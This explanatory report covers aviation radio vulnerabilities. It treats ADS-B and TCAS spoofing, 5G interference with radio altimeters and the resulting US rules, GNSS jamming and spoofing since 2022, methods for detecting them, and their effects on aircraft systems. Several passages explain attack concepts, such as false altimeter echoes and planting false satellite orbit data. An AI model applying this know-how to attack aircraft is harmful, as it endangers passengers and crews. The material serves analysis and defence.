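If an aircraft reports a position midway between two stations, both should receive its message at the same moment. If the message reaches one of them 20 microseconds sooner, the transmitter is 6 km nearer to that station than to the other, and the reported position is false. Four stations are generally enough to calculate the transmitter's position in three dimensions. Comparing arrival times also exposes a genuine aircraft that is reporting a false position because of GNSS spoofing.

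A single transmitter cannot easily defeat this check, since changing the time of transmission shifts every arrival equally. Several coordinated transmitters, each reaching only one station, could in principle defeat it. The stations also need closely synchronised clocks, which interference can affect if they depend on GNSS. Coverage is a bigger limitation because several stations must receive the same message, which is difficult when the aircraft is flying low and impossible for ground stations when it is in mid-ocean.

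Controllers can also compare ADS-B with radar. Primary radar detects echoes from an aircraft's body, so a false aircraft produces no echo. Schäfer and colleagues warned that a small, gradual change to a real aircraft's track might stay within the radar's normal error. The comparison requires authorities to keep paying for radars that ADS-B was partly meant to replace.

Neither method protects TCAS directly. In Washington the controllers could tell crews that they knew of no traffic, but pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when a controller contradicts it. Longo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the aircraft could measure the vertical angle of each reply. A false aircraft has to appear above an airliner to make it descend, but a reply sent from the ground arrives from below. The aircraft could also compare the closing speed with the reply's Doppler shift. Airlines could add these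 checks one aircraft at a time, but the team did not test them.

Their 2026 method for locating a transmitter uses data that aircraft already broadcast. They calculated that it could have narrowed the Washington search to 4.3 square kilometres within an hour, but with only 33% confidence, so by their estimate the transmitter was more likely to be outside that area. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA still had no real-time monitoring for all threats of this kind and had not finished assessing the risks. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, some of which concern forged text messages to cockpits.

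### Why ADS-B messages remain unsigned

Each aircraft could digitally sign its ADS-B messages with a secret key, and anyone could check the signatures with the matching public key. The first difficulty is space, because a common type of signature is 512 bits long, more than four times the length of a whole ADS-B message, and the channel is already crowded in busy airspace. Standards bodies have discussed a way to fit extra data into each transmission, which might make room for authentication.

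Codes can be shorter if the sender and receiver share a secret key, as a 2007 proposal suggested. But any receiver that could check such a code could also forge one, and a key shared by the world's airliners would be hard to keep secret. Armed forces have an easier task because, as Costin and Francillon noted, all the aircraft belong to the same organisation. Civil aviation would need a system, trusted by every country, for issuing and cancelling keys.

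The changeover would also take years, with some aircraft sending signed messages and others not. A receiver that ignored unsigned messages would miss real traffic, but accepting them would let an attacker pose as an older aircraft. TCAS has less room to choose, because its specification requires it to accept any correctly addressed message. Its designers preferred false alarms to missed collision threats, and rejecting doubtful replies could make it miss a real one.

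Signing would stop a stranger from inventing an aircraft or altering a real aircraft's reports, but it would not stop jamming. An aircraft with a spoofed GNSS receiver would also still send false positions with valid signatures.

### Uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft's exposure depends on how its detect-and-avoid functions find other traffic. If they rely on ADS-B alone, a false aircraft can make it leave its route, and jamming can hide a real one. Interrogating other aircraft's transponders also measures their distance. This makes deception harder, but since the 2024 experiments it can no longer be considered impractical. An airliner climbs out of the 4.2 km attack range soon after take-off, whereas a drone that interrogates traffic from low altitude might stay within range for its whole flight.

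An onboard radar or camera lets the drone check for other aircraft without relying on their broadcasts. If these sensors cannot find a reported aircraft, the report may be false, or the aircraft may be real but still too far away to detect. Ignoring the report risks a collision, but avoiding every undetected aircraft lets an attacker steer the drone. One compromise is to point the sensors at the reported position and delay the manoeuvre while there is still time to confirm the target, then avoid it anyway if that time runs out. An attacker could still force some unnecessary manoeuvres, so the drone also needs enough clear space around its route to make them safely.

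## Radio altimeters, 5G networks and false height readings, 2020 to 2026

A radio altimeter uses neither satellites nor messages from other aircraft, so the attacks described so far do not affect it directly. But it has to detect a faint echo among other signals on nearby frequencies, and it cannot distinguish that echo from a signal that resembles it. Since 2020 the main concern has been interference from mobile phone masts rather than deliberate attacks.

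### Measuring height with a frequency sweep

The common type of altimeter transmits continuously towards the ground, within a band from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz, while steadily raising its frequency. An echo from a height h returns after a time 2h/c. By then the transmitter has moved to a slightly higher frequency. The altimeter mixes the echo with the outgoing signal, which produces a tone at the difference f between the two frequencies. If the frequency rises by B over a time T, then f = (B/T) × (2h/c), which gives

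h = c·f·T/(2B)

An aircraft at 60 metres receives its altimeter's echo after 0.4 microseconds. If the altimeter sweeps 100 MHz in 5 milliseconds, the outgoing frequency has risen by 8 kHz by the time the echo arrives, so f is 8 kHz. At 30 metres, f would be 4 kHz.

A strong transmission in a neighbouring band can disturb this measurement in two ways. First, it can overload the receiver's amplifier. No filter cuts off sharply at the edge of the band, so some of the outside signal gets through, and if it is strong enough, the amplifier can no longer amplify the echo properly and the tone fades or disappears. Second, every transmitter emits a little power outside its own band. Any that falls between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz raises the noise around the tone, and the altimeter cannot filter it out without losing the echo too. In either case, the altimeter may show no height or a wrong one.

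An automatic landing system uses the radio altimeter's height reading to time the flare, when it raises the nose just before touchdown, and to reduce power. Terrain, windshear and collision warnings also depend on this reading.

### The dispute over the lower C-band

In March 2020 the FCC, which licenses civil use of radio frequencies in the United States, opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz (the lower C-band) to mobile networks. The band had carried satellite signals too weak to interfere with altimeters. In May the Aerospace Industries Association petitioned the FCC to limit the new transmissions. That October RTCA, which develops US avionics standards, published a study warning of harmful interference to altimeters. The FCC still began auctioning the band in December. It did not rule on the petition until *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), which granted part of it.

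In December 2021, as satellite operators were clearing the first part of the band, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding safety order. It barred certain operations that rely on the altimeter, including automatic landings and approaches in the lowest visibility, wherever official notices warned of 5G interference. Mobile carriers limited their masts around airports and delayed full power for more than a year, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026).

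From July 2023, a second directive, issued that May, extended the limits across the contiguous United States for aircraft without a protected altimeter. From February 2024, US airlines could not fly there without a protected altimeter. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) repeats the agency's 2023 estimate that almost 7,000 of about 8,000 US-registered transport and commuter aeroplanes already had suitable equipment. An external filter costs up to about $14,000 with installation, and an aircraft needs two or three. Replacing the altimeter instead can cost $120,000.

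The carriers had reason to complain, since they had paid for these frequencies and part of the problem was that altimeters picked up signals from outside their own band. They still voluntarily agreed to limit their power and spillover until January 2028. The 2020 rules allowed spillover of −13 dBm per megahertz into the altimeter band, and the carriers promised to keep it to −48 dBm, more than 3,000 times less. They built quickly despite these limits, and Verizon told the FCC that its network in the band had reached more than 222 million people by August 2023.

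The lack of accidents is weak evidence of how unprotected altimeters would cope with the full power that the rules allowed, because the carriers were transmitting under extra limits and most airliners had filters or new altimeters. One commenter on the FAA's later proposal argued that no systemic interference had occurred and that the existing measures were working, and the FCC describes the coexistence as successful. The FAA justified its directives mainly by what could happen, such as an unnoticed error just before touchdown or crews learning to ignore warnings after too many false ones.

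Canada initially relied more on restricting 5G masts, with exclusion zones around airports and limits on upward transmissions. It removed the exclusion zones on 1 July 2026, and its remaining limits protect only aircraft with interference-tolerant altimeters. The FAA therefore extended its restrictions to US aircraft flying in Canada, without the usual prior public comment period. Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes New 5G-Related Restrictions for Helicopters in Canada* that the agency proposed limits for helicopters too in October.

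### The upper C-band and the 2026 rule

A July 2025 law required the FCC to auction at least 100 MHz of spectrum between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz within two years. On 22 July 2026 the FCC decided to auction 160 MHz, up to 4.14 GHz. This reduces the gap between mobile networks and altimeters from 220 MHz to 60 MHz. Boeing and Honeywell both told the FAA that no existing altimeter could tolerate the interference, so airlines that have just fitted filters will have to modify the same equipment again.

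The FAA signed its final rule on 24 July. It applies to every aircraft that has a radio altimeter and flies under the general operating rules in the contiguous United States, but does not require anyone to install one. US airlines and larger foreign airliners have until 30 December 2030 to comply, the day before the first new mobile services may start. Everyone else has until 31 October 2034, though the FAA may restrict their use of older altimeters in the meantime. Most airliners carry two or three altimeters. The FAA estimates that each altimeter will cost $80,000 to $120,000 on an aeroplane, including installation, and $40,000 on a helicopter.

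| Aircraft | Deadline | Estimated total cost | Rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | 30 December 2030 | $1.5–2.2 billion | Yes |
| Foreign airliners with at least 30 seats or a payload above 7,500 lb | 30 December 2030 | $0.9–1.3 billion | No |
| Other US civil aircraft with altimeters | 31 October 2034 | $2.4–3.4 billion | Yes |
| Other foreign aircraft with altimeters | 31 October 2034 | about $0.1 billion | No |

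The auction winners will pay for the rebates in proportion to their bids. The FCC expects the rebates to total between $3.83 billion and $5.71 billion. It set a fixed amount for each category of aircraft rather than basing rebates on actual costs. Owners can claim a rebate only after completing the work, and only if they meet the deadline for that aircraft.

Wireless carriers opposed paying for rebates on radio altimeter upgrades, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July*. Their trade association, CTIA, argued that airlines were not losing any of their own frequencies. The FCC accepted that point but made the rebates a licence condition, because bidders needed to know when they could switch on their networks. It excluded foreign airlines because their aircraft fly in and out of the country. In September, they asked to be included, according to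 Neenan (2026) in *International Airlines Seek Rebates for Gear Upgrades Tied to FCC Auction Rules*. By 19 October, the FCC had proposed the details of the scheme, according to Ryan (2026) in *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*.

The FCC (2026) said the spectrum sale could add at least $422 billion to GDP, but that estimate is uncertain. It appears to be a wireless industry figure scaled up to 160 MHz. Consultants working for CTIA, the industry's trade group, had estimated $264 billion for each additional 100 MHz, and 1.6 times that is about $422 billion.

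### How much interference the new altimeters must tolerate

The FAA's standard is a "mask", a list of the signal strengths that an altimeter must withstand at each frequency while still measuring height correctly. The FAA calculated it for an aircraft 35 feet (11 metres) from a mast transmitting at the highest permitted power. The mobile signal there is 0.4 dBW (decibels relative to one watt) per square metre per megahertz, and a 6 dB safety margin raises that to 6.4. The mask requires altimeters to tolerate 9.5 at 4.14 GHz, which is 3.1 dB higher.

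Permitted spillover into the altimeter band comes to −93 at 35 feet. Adding the 6 dB margin and another 5 dB for several transmitters on one mast gives −82, which is exactly what the altimeter must tolerate, so there is no headroom left.

CTIA thought these assumptions too cautious. It proposed separations of 300 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically, and argued that masts rarely carry several base stations, since more than 88% of the nearly 12,500 sites it surveyed had only one. The FAA replied that it had found more than 230 places with three transmitters, and that it does not trade safety at one location against safety at another. A helicopter may land close to a rooftop antenna, and a terrain warning is most useful when an aircraft is somewhere it should not be. CTIA's averages suggest that few flights will meet the worst case, but they don't resolve the FAA's concern about individual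 locations.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency objected that new altimeters built only to the FAA's mask might need replacing again if other countries adopt an international industry standard due in March 2027. The FAA decided that waiting for that standard would put the 2030 deadline at risk.

### Flight 1951

The mask covers heights up to 500 feet. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted it to go higher and cited Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, in which a height error began well above 500 feet.

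In February 2009 the Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam at about 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter showed −8 feet. The automatic throttle used that altimeter, so it switched to the mode meant for the last moments before touchdown and reduced the engines to idle. The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which was working, and kept raising the nose to stay on the glide slope. Low thrust did not look odd at first because the aircraft was descending to the glide slope from above. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and the aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board.

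A faulty altimeter system caused the incident, not 5G or an attack. The incident shows that a wrong height can be dangerous even with no terrain nearby, because other equipment acts on it. It also supports the pilots' point that an error high up can leave little time to recover lower down. The FAA still declined to extend the mask, reasoning that mobile antennas may stand no more than 450 feet above the ground, so their signals weaken as an aircraft climbs. That reasoning is sound for mobile antennas but does not cover other sources of false readings.

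### Deliberate false echoes

An attacker can deceive a radio altimeter without jamming it by sending back a convincing copy of its own sweep as a second echo. The copy's arrival time determines the height it suggests and, as with TCAS replies, each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres. If a device directly below the aircraft could repeat the sweep instantly, its copy would arrive with the real echo and show the correct height. Any delay makes the aircraft seem higher. To make it seem lower, the device has to predict the sweep and transmit early. A reading that is too high could delay the flare or suppress a terrain warning, while one that is too low could cause a false warning or an early reduction in thrust.

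Little has been published on spoofing aircraft radio altimeters. *Safety vs. Security*, a 2019 paper on attacks against cockpit systems, considered false alarms from the basic terrain warning system. One of the system's modes sounds when the ground seems to be approaching too quickly, so false echoes that suggest a rapid loss of height could trigger it. The paper notes that the attacker would have to predict the phase of the altimeter's signal, but that the sweep frequency is standardised.

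The attacker would also need several directional antennas under the approach path, because an aircraft travelling at 130 knots covers 67 metres every second and would quickly cross the beam of any one antenna. To target an aircraft 500 feet up on a normal descent at that speed, the site would have to be about 1.7 miles from the runway. The equipment must be almost directly beneath one particular aircraft, whereas a GNSS jammer can affect airliners hundreds of kilometres away. A false warning would probably make the crew abandon the landing, which is disruptive but much less dangerous than a false height during an automatic landing in fog.

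Researchers have shown with real hardware that the principle works on car radars, which also measure distance with a frequency sweep. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a single rogue radar to give another radar a false distance and a matching false speed. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, found this difficult with off-the-shelf equipment because car radars sweep fast and motion shifts their high frequencies considerably. They used simulation to test their methods for following a radar's signal. Altimeters work at much lower frequencies, which should make their signals easier to follow, but an attacker would have to follow the signal from an aircraft passing overhead at 130 knots.

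The new US standard offers little protection against a false echo. An altimeter must tolerate a signal more than a billion times stronger at 4.14 GHz than inside its own band. A spoofer would transmit inside that band, where the filter has to let signals through. The standard's mask sets limits on noise and includes no test of whether an echo is genuine. Manufacturers can also meet the rule with altimeters built to the older equipment standard, so it does not require a less predictable sweep.

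One possible defence is to make the altimeter's frequency sweep unpredictable. *BlueFMCW* (2020) proposes a radar that hops randomly between frequencies, so an attacker cannot synchronise with it in advance. This would make a false low reading much harder to produce. It would be less effective against a device that makes the aircraft seem too high by repeating the signal it receives after a short delay.

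Comparing an aircraft's radio altimeters with each other could have exposed the fault on Flight 1951, but a false echo from the ground could reach all of them at once. A better check is to compare the reading with barometric altitude and the known height of the ground below. That would catch an error of hundreds of feet, but perhaps not one of ten or twenty feet just before touchdown.

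## The spread of interference since 2022 and how it is counted

Attacks on radio altimeters remain mostly theoretical, but airliners encounter GNSS jamming and spoofing every day, mainly near war zones. Much of what researchers know about the extent of this interference comes from the aircraft's ADS-B reports, which include the aircraft's position and an estimate of how reliable that position is.

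### From Ukraine to the India–Pakistan border

Interference became a regular problem for airlines in Europe after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued a safety bulletin on GNSS outages that year and had published a fourth revision by 2026.

Two GPS disruptions in the United States in 2022 had no known connection with a war. In January, GPS was unreliable around Denver for more than a day, and investigators traced this to a transmitter that was interfering by accident. GPS also became unreliable around Dallas in October, and the FAA rerouted flights and closed a runway. The Dallas interference stopped before anyone publicly identified its source. Accounts disagree on whether it was jamming or spoofing, and without a transmitter to examine, only the loss of reliable GPS is firmly established.

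The first wave of airliner spoofing came in September 2023, north of Baghdad. OPSGROUP received about 20 very similar reports. The aircraft's position became uncertain, the inertial systems appeared to fail and the clocks showed the wrong time. Some crews could no longer navigate on their own and needed headings from controllers. By November, the month after the war in Gaza began, the group had 50 reports, and the newer ones came from around Cairo, Tel Aviv and Beirut.

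Spoofing reached several more regions in 2024. The table lists the main ones in OPSGROUP's report and where affected aircraft appeared to be.

| Region | Spoofing recorded from | Usual false position |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | By November 2023 | Beirut, then Amman; also Cairo and Tel Aviv for flights near Egypt |
| Black Sea coasts | March 2024 | Simferopol, with a second position near Krasnodar from June |
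| Baltic states and southern Finland | 2024 | Smolensk |
| Western Russia | 2024 | Moscow and Yaroslavl |
| India–Pakistan border | May 2024 | Points along the border |

The pattern could change within a week, or even a day. By August 2024, Iraq had become a minor location, while the airspace around Cyprus had more spoofed flights than any other in the world. Shorter episodes also occurred near Beijing in May and along the border between North and South Korea in June.

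CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic control providers, still lists the Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Baltic, Pakistan and India among the areas with the worst interference, and adds the Arctic and Myanmar.

Ships provide separate evidence because they also broadcast their GNSS positions, through a system called AIS. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) searched AIS reports from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026. It found recurring signs of spoofing near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, Novorossiysk, Sevastopol and Haifa, and a rare episode in Moscow, where the vessels were probably on the river. Ships in Haifa harbour often appeared to be near Queen Alia airport in Amman. Aircraft around Cyprus began showing the same false position in August 2024, so the operators in the eastern Mediterranean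 were probably still using it, or had returned to it, more than a year later.

### Who transmits, and at whom

OPSGROUP's examples of military spoofing come from Israel, Ukraine and Russia. The equipment includes truck-mounted Russian systems such as the Zhitel and Krasukha. Police and security agencies also jam or spoof GPS to force down drones at borders and large events, including the 2024 Olympics. Drivers who want to hide from tracking devices still use jammers, as they did near Newark, but OPSGROUP could not verify that these jammers currently affect civil aviation.

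The workgroup's conclusion that nobody was deliberately targeting airliners fits the data. Large numbers of aircraft receive the same false position, often hundreds of kilometres from where they are. Someone trying to mislead one flight would do better to start with a false position close to the true one and shift it slowly, as researchers did when they demonstrated covert takeovers. The mix of affected aircraft types also largely matches the ordinary traffic in each region.

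ADS-B data can't show what the operator of a jammer or spoofer intended, and military units rarely explain themselves. After Ukraine destroyed an oil rig in the Black Sea, its navy accused Russia of using the site "to endanger civilian navigation". OPSGROUP thought the signals there were aimed at ships and that aircraft also received them. Operators must know by now that their signals reach airliners, even if they aren't targeting them.

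### Finding interference in ADS-B data

Aircraft broadcast two values that describe the quality of their position. NACp indicates its accuracy, and NIC indicates its integrity, as the radius of a circle that should almost certainly contain the aircraft. Higher values mean a smaller error or radius. US rules require a NACp of at least 8, meaning an error under 93 metres, and a NIC of at least 7, meaning a radius under 370 metres.

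Jamming lowers these values. Noise drowns out some of the satellite signals, so the receiver's position estimate becomes less certain.

GPSJAM, a website run by the data analyst John Wiseman, uses this effect to draw a daily map of the world. It divides the map into hexagons and calculates the share of aircraft in each that reported poor accuracy that day. A hexagon is green if the share is below 2%, yellow from 2% to 10%, and red above 10%. The method is simple and works well for interference that continues for hours. But poor reported accuracy doesn't identify the cause, and a spoofed aircraft can still report good accuracy.

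Counterfeits that agree with each other can leave these values high, just as they can pass RAIM. Researchers therefore look for movements that no airliner could make. If pₖ is the position in one report and tₖ is the time a ground receiver picked it up, the apparent speed since the previous report is

v = |pₖ − pₖ₋₁| / (tₖ − tₖ₋₁)

Suppose an aircraft reports a position near Larnaca in Cyprus and, a minute later, reports that it is at Beirut airport, about 200 km away. Its apparent speed is 3.3 km per second, more than ten times that of a cruising airliner.

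OPSGROUP's figures came from a group at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and its partner, SkAI Data Services. They ran detection algorithms on data from the OpenSky Network, a research network that collects ADS-B messages from volunteers' receivers, and counted the spoofed flights for each false position. They warned that this method misses some spoofing and that the true number could be much higher. For example, a slow, covert takeover would produce no sudden jump in the reported position.

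Researchers at Stanford published a related method in 2024. It estimates each aircraft's speed with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for smoothing noisy measurements, and flags reports with speeds above 650 metres per second. It then looks for places where the flagged reports cluster.

The weak point is the clocks in the volunteers' receivers. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 125 metres in half a second. If two receivers' clocks disagree, so that position reports made half a second apart appear to be only a tenth of a second apart, the calculated speed is 1,250 metres per second, even though the aircraft flew normally and both positions are correct.

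Park, Lee and Son (2026) added a check for this in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*. They start with the same speed test. For each suspect report, they take about 100 neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leave out the suspect one, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. If the suspect position lies on the curve, the clock was probably wrong. They keep the report only if it is unusually far from both the curve and the previous report. The threshold for "unusually far" depends on how closely that aircraft's normal reports follow their own curve.

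The last step is to look for other aircraft with the same problem. The method groups anomalies that occur within 35 km of each other horizontally, 2.5 km vertically and 75 minutes in time. An event must involve at least two aircraft, and the method requires more anomalies where traffic is dense, because coincidences are more likely there.

The team tested this on 607 million reports from Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. For part of that time, an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS in the airspace that Incheon controls in South Korea. The speed test flagged 54,309 reports while the notice was in force, and the curve test discarded 93% of them. The rest of the process left 250 events, compared with none in the four weeks before the notice and 19 in the four weeks after. The Stanford method, applied to the same flagged reports, found 56 events before the notice,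 47 during it and 30 afterwards.

That is a good result for the new method, but the notice is only a rough check on it, because it didn't give the time of each disruption and covered a much smaller area than the data. The 19 later events could be false alarms or real interference that continued after the notice expired.

More than 99% of the anomalies during the notice had quality values that met the US minimum, so a map based on those values alone would have missed them. The method selects position jumps, which are typical of spoofing, and ignores aircraft that lost their position through jamming, so such maps don't necessarily miss 99% of all interference.

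Aircraft in the same place can also react differently to interference. In one event south of Seoul on 5 January 2026, six of the 14 aircraft that crossed the area reported false positions and the other eight did not, perhaps because they had different receivers.

Winkel and colleagues used a stricter test for ships. The reported positions of at least two vessels had to jump from the same area, typically within 10 km of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. This should happen if their receivers lock on to the same counterfeit signals. Around Kaliningrad and Novorossiysk, several ships appeared to travel around the same perfectly smooth circle.

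Even this test produced doubtful results in Amsterdam, where similar jumps recurred every day and probably came from faulty data. Near St Petersburg, the data contained no ship positions for three days in an area of about 25 by 50 km, which could mean heavy interference or just poor reception of the ships' broadcasts.

### How many flights?

The most widely quoted figures come from OPSGROUP, which put the number of spoofed flights at 300 a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. Its report calls this a 500% increase, but a fivefold rise is an increase of 400%. The January figure is also a little unclear, because the report elsewhere gives 300 as the average for the first half of the year, although its chart shows the number rising from April.

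The Zurich group's more precise monthly total was 41,000 spoofed flights from 15 July to 15 August 2024, or about 1,300 a day. This is somewhat below 1,500 a day, but the two figures are roughly consistent if spoofing was still increasing. The world's airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so spoofing affected between 1% and 2% of them. The share was far higher in the eastern Mediterranean and close to zero across most of the world.

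The group could assign only 17,000 of the 41,000 flights to a region, because jamming often came before the spoofing and hid the aircraft's last true position. Regions where operators jam first, such as the Black Sea coast of Turkey, are therefore probably underrepresented in the regional breakdown.

CANSO cites the same OPSGROUP report for a rise from 300 incidents of spoofing and jamming a day to more than 3,000. OPSGROUP's headline figure of 1,500 covers only spoofed flights, so adding jamming would raise it. But OPSGROUP's starting figure of 300 also covers only spoofing, so it should be higher too if jamming is included. The rise from 300 to 1,500 uses the same measure for both figures.

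Counts of pilots' reports depend on whether crews notice the interference and report it, and on whether anyone collects the reports. Crews who meet spoofing on every flight to Beirut, for example, may stop reporting it. The count can therefore rise because reporting has improved, or fall because crews have got used to the interference, even when the amount of interference hasn't changed.

### The North Sea, 9 November 2026

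On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the North Sea and the surrounding countries lost GPS for about 20 minutes. A KLM crew reported that both of its GPS systems had failed, and a Scandinavian Airlines crew told controllers that someone had jammed them (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack*). Seven aircraft had navigation problems while approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and controllers guided them down safely.

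*GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, an analysis by the flight-data company HEXBIRD, reports disruption from 17:08 to 17:27 UTC. GPSJAM's map for that day stayed green.

A simple calculation shows how a daily map can miss such an event. Suppose 1,000 aircraft cross one of the map's hexagons in a day, evenly spaced, and each takes three minutes. During the 19 minutes of jamming, about 15 of them would be inside it at some point. Even if all 15 lost GPS, that is only 1.5% of the day's aircraft, which is below the 2% needed to turn the hexagon yellow. A map of that one hour would show about 35% and be bright red. (Real traffic is heavier in the evening than at night, which would push the daily share up, but some receivers would probably have kept working.)

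Two weeks later, newspapers covered the same event, reporting that a Russian warship might have jammed 140 passenger flights near Britain. *Ρωσία* (Πογιατζή, 2026), a Greek-language account of a report in Britain's i Paper, gives the same date and duration and attributes the count to HEXBIRD. Only about 40 of the 140 aircraft were in or near British-controlled airspace. *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026), a Danish report, places most of them over the North Sea, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. The flights were linked to Britain partly by their routes, which included Edinburgh to Rome and Manchester to Hurghada in Egypt.

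According to HEXBIRD's summary, about 80 aircraft lost GPS, not 140. The larger figure may include aircraft whose accuracy fell without a complete loss, or it may come from a different version of the analysis. The count for this short event therefore depends on what is included: seven aircraft had problems on approach to Schiphol, 40 were in British airspace, about 80 lost GPS, and 140 may have been affected in some way.

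HEXBIRD used line of sight to locate the source. Each affected aircraft must have been within the transmitter's radio horizon, so the transmitter must lie inside a circle around that aircraft. For an antenna 20 metres above the sea, the radio-horizon formula gives a radius of about 450 km for an airliner at 11,000 metres but only 150 km for one at 1,000 metres, so low aircraft narrow the search most. The transmitter should lie where all the circles overlap. Aircraft that kept their GPS also help, because the transmitter is less likely to be in plain view of many of them, though the mixed results near Seoul are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single aircraft.

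The method needs no special equipment and works on past data. It is less precise than a direction-finding antenna, and it assumes a single transmitter. It can also work for spoofing if enough aircraft report a true position just before their reported positions jump, but the false positions do not indicate where the transmitter is.

HEXBIRD's best fit was at sea level, north of the Dutch island of Texel. Wiseman's analysis, which the Dutch press reported, gives the same place but may be the same work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Dutch air traffic control considered jamming plausible, according to Dagblad010's *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (2026).

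Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area at the time. Three of them, the *Lady R*, *Lady D* and *Maia-1*, are under EU sanctions for carrying arms, and a Russian warship was escorting them. A ship in this group is the leading suspect because the source was at sea level and was where the group was at the time. But the evidence is circumstantial, and HEXBIRD itself said nobody had proved the convoy responsible. The Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure is investigating.

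Some commentators were more certain. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), a post by the navigation-resilience charity, calls the interference a Russian attack on NATO countries and the first in memory to reach so far west of Kaliningrad. An expert quoted by Martinsen also thought it was the first of its kind so far west. But Gore-Langton reported it as the second large jamming event in Dutch airspace in 2026. Both can be true if the earlier signals came from a transmitter further east.

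The motive is just as uncertain. A Dutch defence analyst thought the incident fitted a campaign to spread fear and uncertainty in Europe. But if the warship was the source, it may have been protecting its convoy from drones.

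## What false satellite signals do inside an airliner

Maps based on ADS-B show where aircraft receive false signals, but not what those signals do on board. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential aircraft systems that depend on GPS. Some check GPS data against other sensors, while others use it unchecked. According to *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation on radio-frequency interference (Murphy, 2026), manufacturers designed these checks to catch failed signals, and nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing. Pilots can usually tell the flight management system to ignore GPS, but they cannot disconnect the receiver from all the other systems that use it.

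### The receiver

Spoofing typically moves the GPS position by 60 to more than 200 nautical miles in a short time. A receiver could reject such a jump by comparing the new position with the last one, but jamming often comes first and leaves it with no recent position to compare. The receiver then sends a false position, altitude, speed, time and date to other equipment as valid data.

When the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver usually finds the real satellites again. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. A receiver that shows the correct position and time again may still hold false orbital data.

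OPSGROUP explains how this could happen. Suppose the receiver is tracking satellites 1 to 10 when jamming begins. The spoofer then imitates satellites 13 to 20 and sends false orbital data for them, with time stamps a few hours in the future. After the aircraft leaves the area, the receiver returns to satellites 1 to 10. Its stored data for those satellites is still good, so everything looks normal.

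Over the next hour or more, some of those satellites set and the real satellites 13 to 20 begin to rise. Each one broadcasts its correct orbit, but the receiver keeps the stored false data because it has a later time stamp. The receiver now times the real signal correctly but calculates the wrong position for the satellite that sent it. RAIM can exclude one such satellite. As more rise, most measurements become inconsistent and the aircraft's calculated position gets worse. Many receivers respond with a "warm" restart, which begins the search again without erasing the stored orbits. Clearing them takes a "cold" restart or a power cycle.

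This may have happened to United Airlines flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft encountered spoofing early in the flight and reported a jagged, jumping track the rest of the way. A drifting inertial system would have produced a smooth error. OPSGROUP thought the receiver was repeatedly restarting with a mixture of good and bad orbit data. That explanation fits the track but isn't proven. Receivers also differ in when they replace stored orbit data, so the same spoofing may not affect them all.

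### The flight management system

If the flight management system accepts the false position, the autopilot corrects for an error that doesn't exist and turns the aircraft off its route, much as the yacht left its course in the 2013 test. The crew may notice a map shift, an unexpected turn or a message that the GPS and calculated positions disagree. A smaller error may cause no obvious change. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, warns in *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025) that some systems give GNSS priority even when their inertial and radio positions are valid.

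A false satellite position can also disable the backup from radio beacons. The flight management system chooses beacons from a database based on the aircraft's calculated position. If it places the aircraft over Crimea when it is really over Turkey, it may try to tune beacons that are out of range and reject nearby ones as too distant. Honeywell, which makes such systems, found that people had mistaken this for a radio fault. Tuning a nearby beacon by hand gives the system a usable position again, though a less certain one. In some aircraft, the system instead switches quickly from one position source to the next until only dead reckoning is left.

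An implausible wind reading can be a sign of false satellite signals. The aircraft calculates wind from the difference between its speed through the air and its speed over the ground. OPSGROUP published a photograph from an Airbus A320 over Iraq whose calculated position was correct but whose GPS ground speed read zero. If an aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots used that value, it would calculate a 450-knot headwind.

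### Why some inertial positions become false

Hybrid inertial systems use GPS to correct their drift. If pᴵ is the inertial position and pᴳ is the GPS position, a simplified version of the correction is

pᴴ = pᴵ + K (pᴳ − pᴵ)

where pᴴ is the hybrid position and K, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the GPS data. Suppose K is 0.1 and the GPS position is 5 km wrong. If each update starts from the last corrected position, the hybrid position is 0.5 km wrong after one update and 4.4 km wrong after twenty.

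Real units use a Kalman filter, which continuously adjusts the weight and estimates the errors of the gyroscopes and accelerometers. If a false GPS drift causes the filter to estimate a gyroscope error that doesn't exist, it can keep applying the wrong correction after the spoofing ends. The filter can also reject GPS positions too far from its prediction, which helps against a sudden jump, but a slow drift may pass. Long jamming also weakens this test, because the inertial prediction becomes less certain and the filter has to allow a larger difference.

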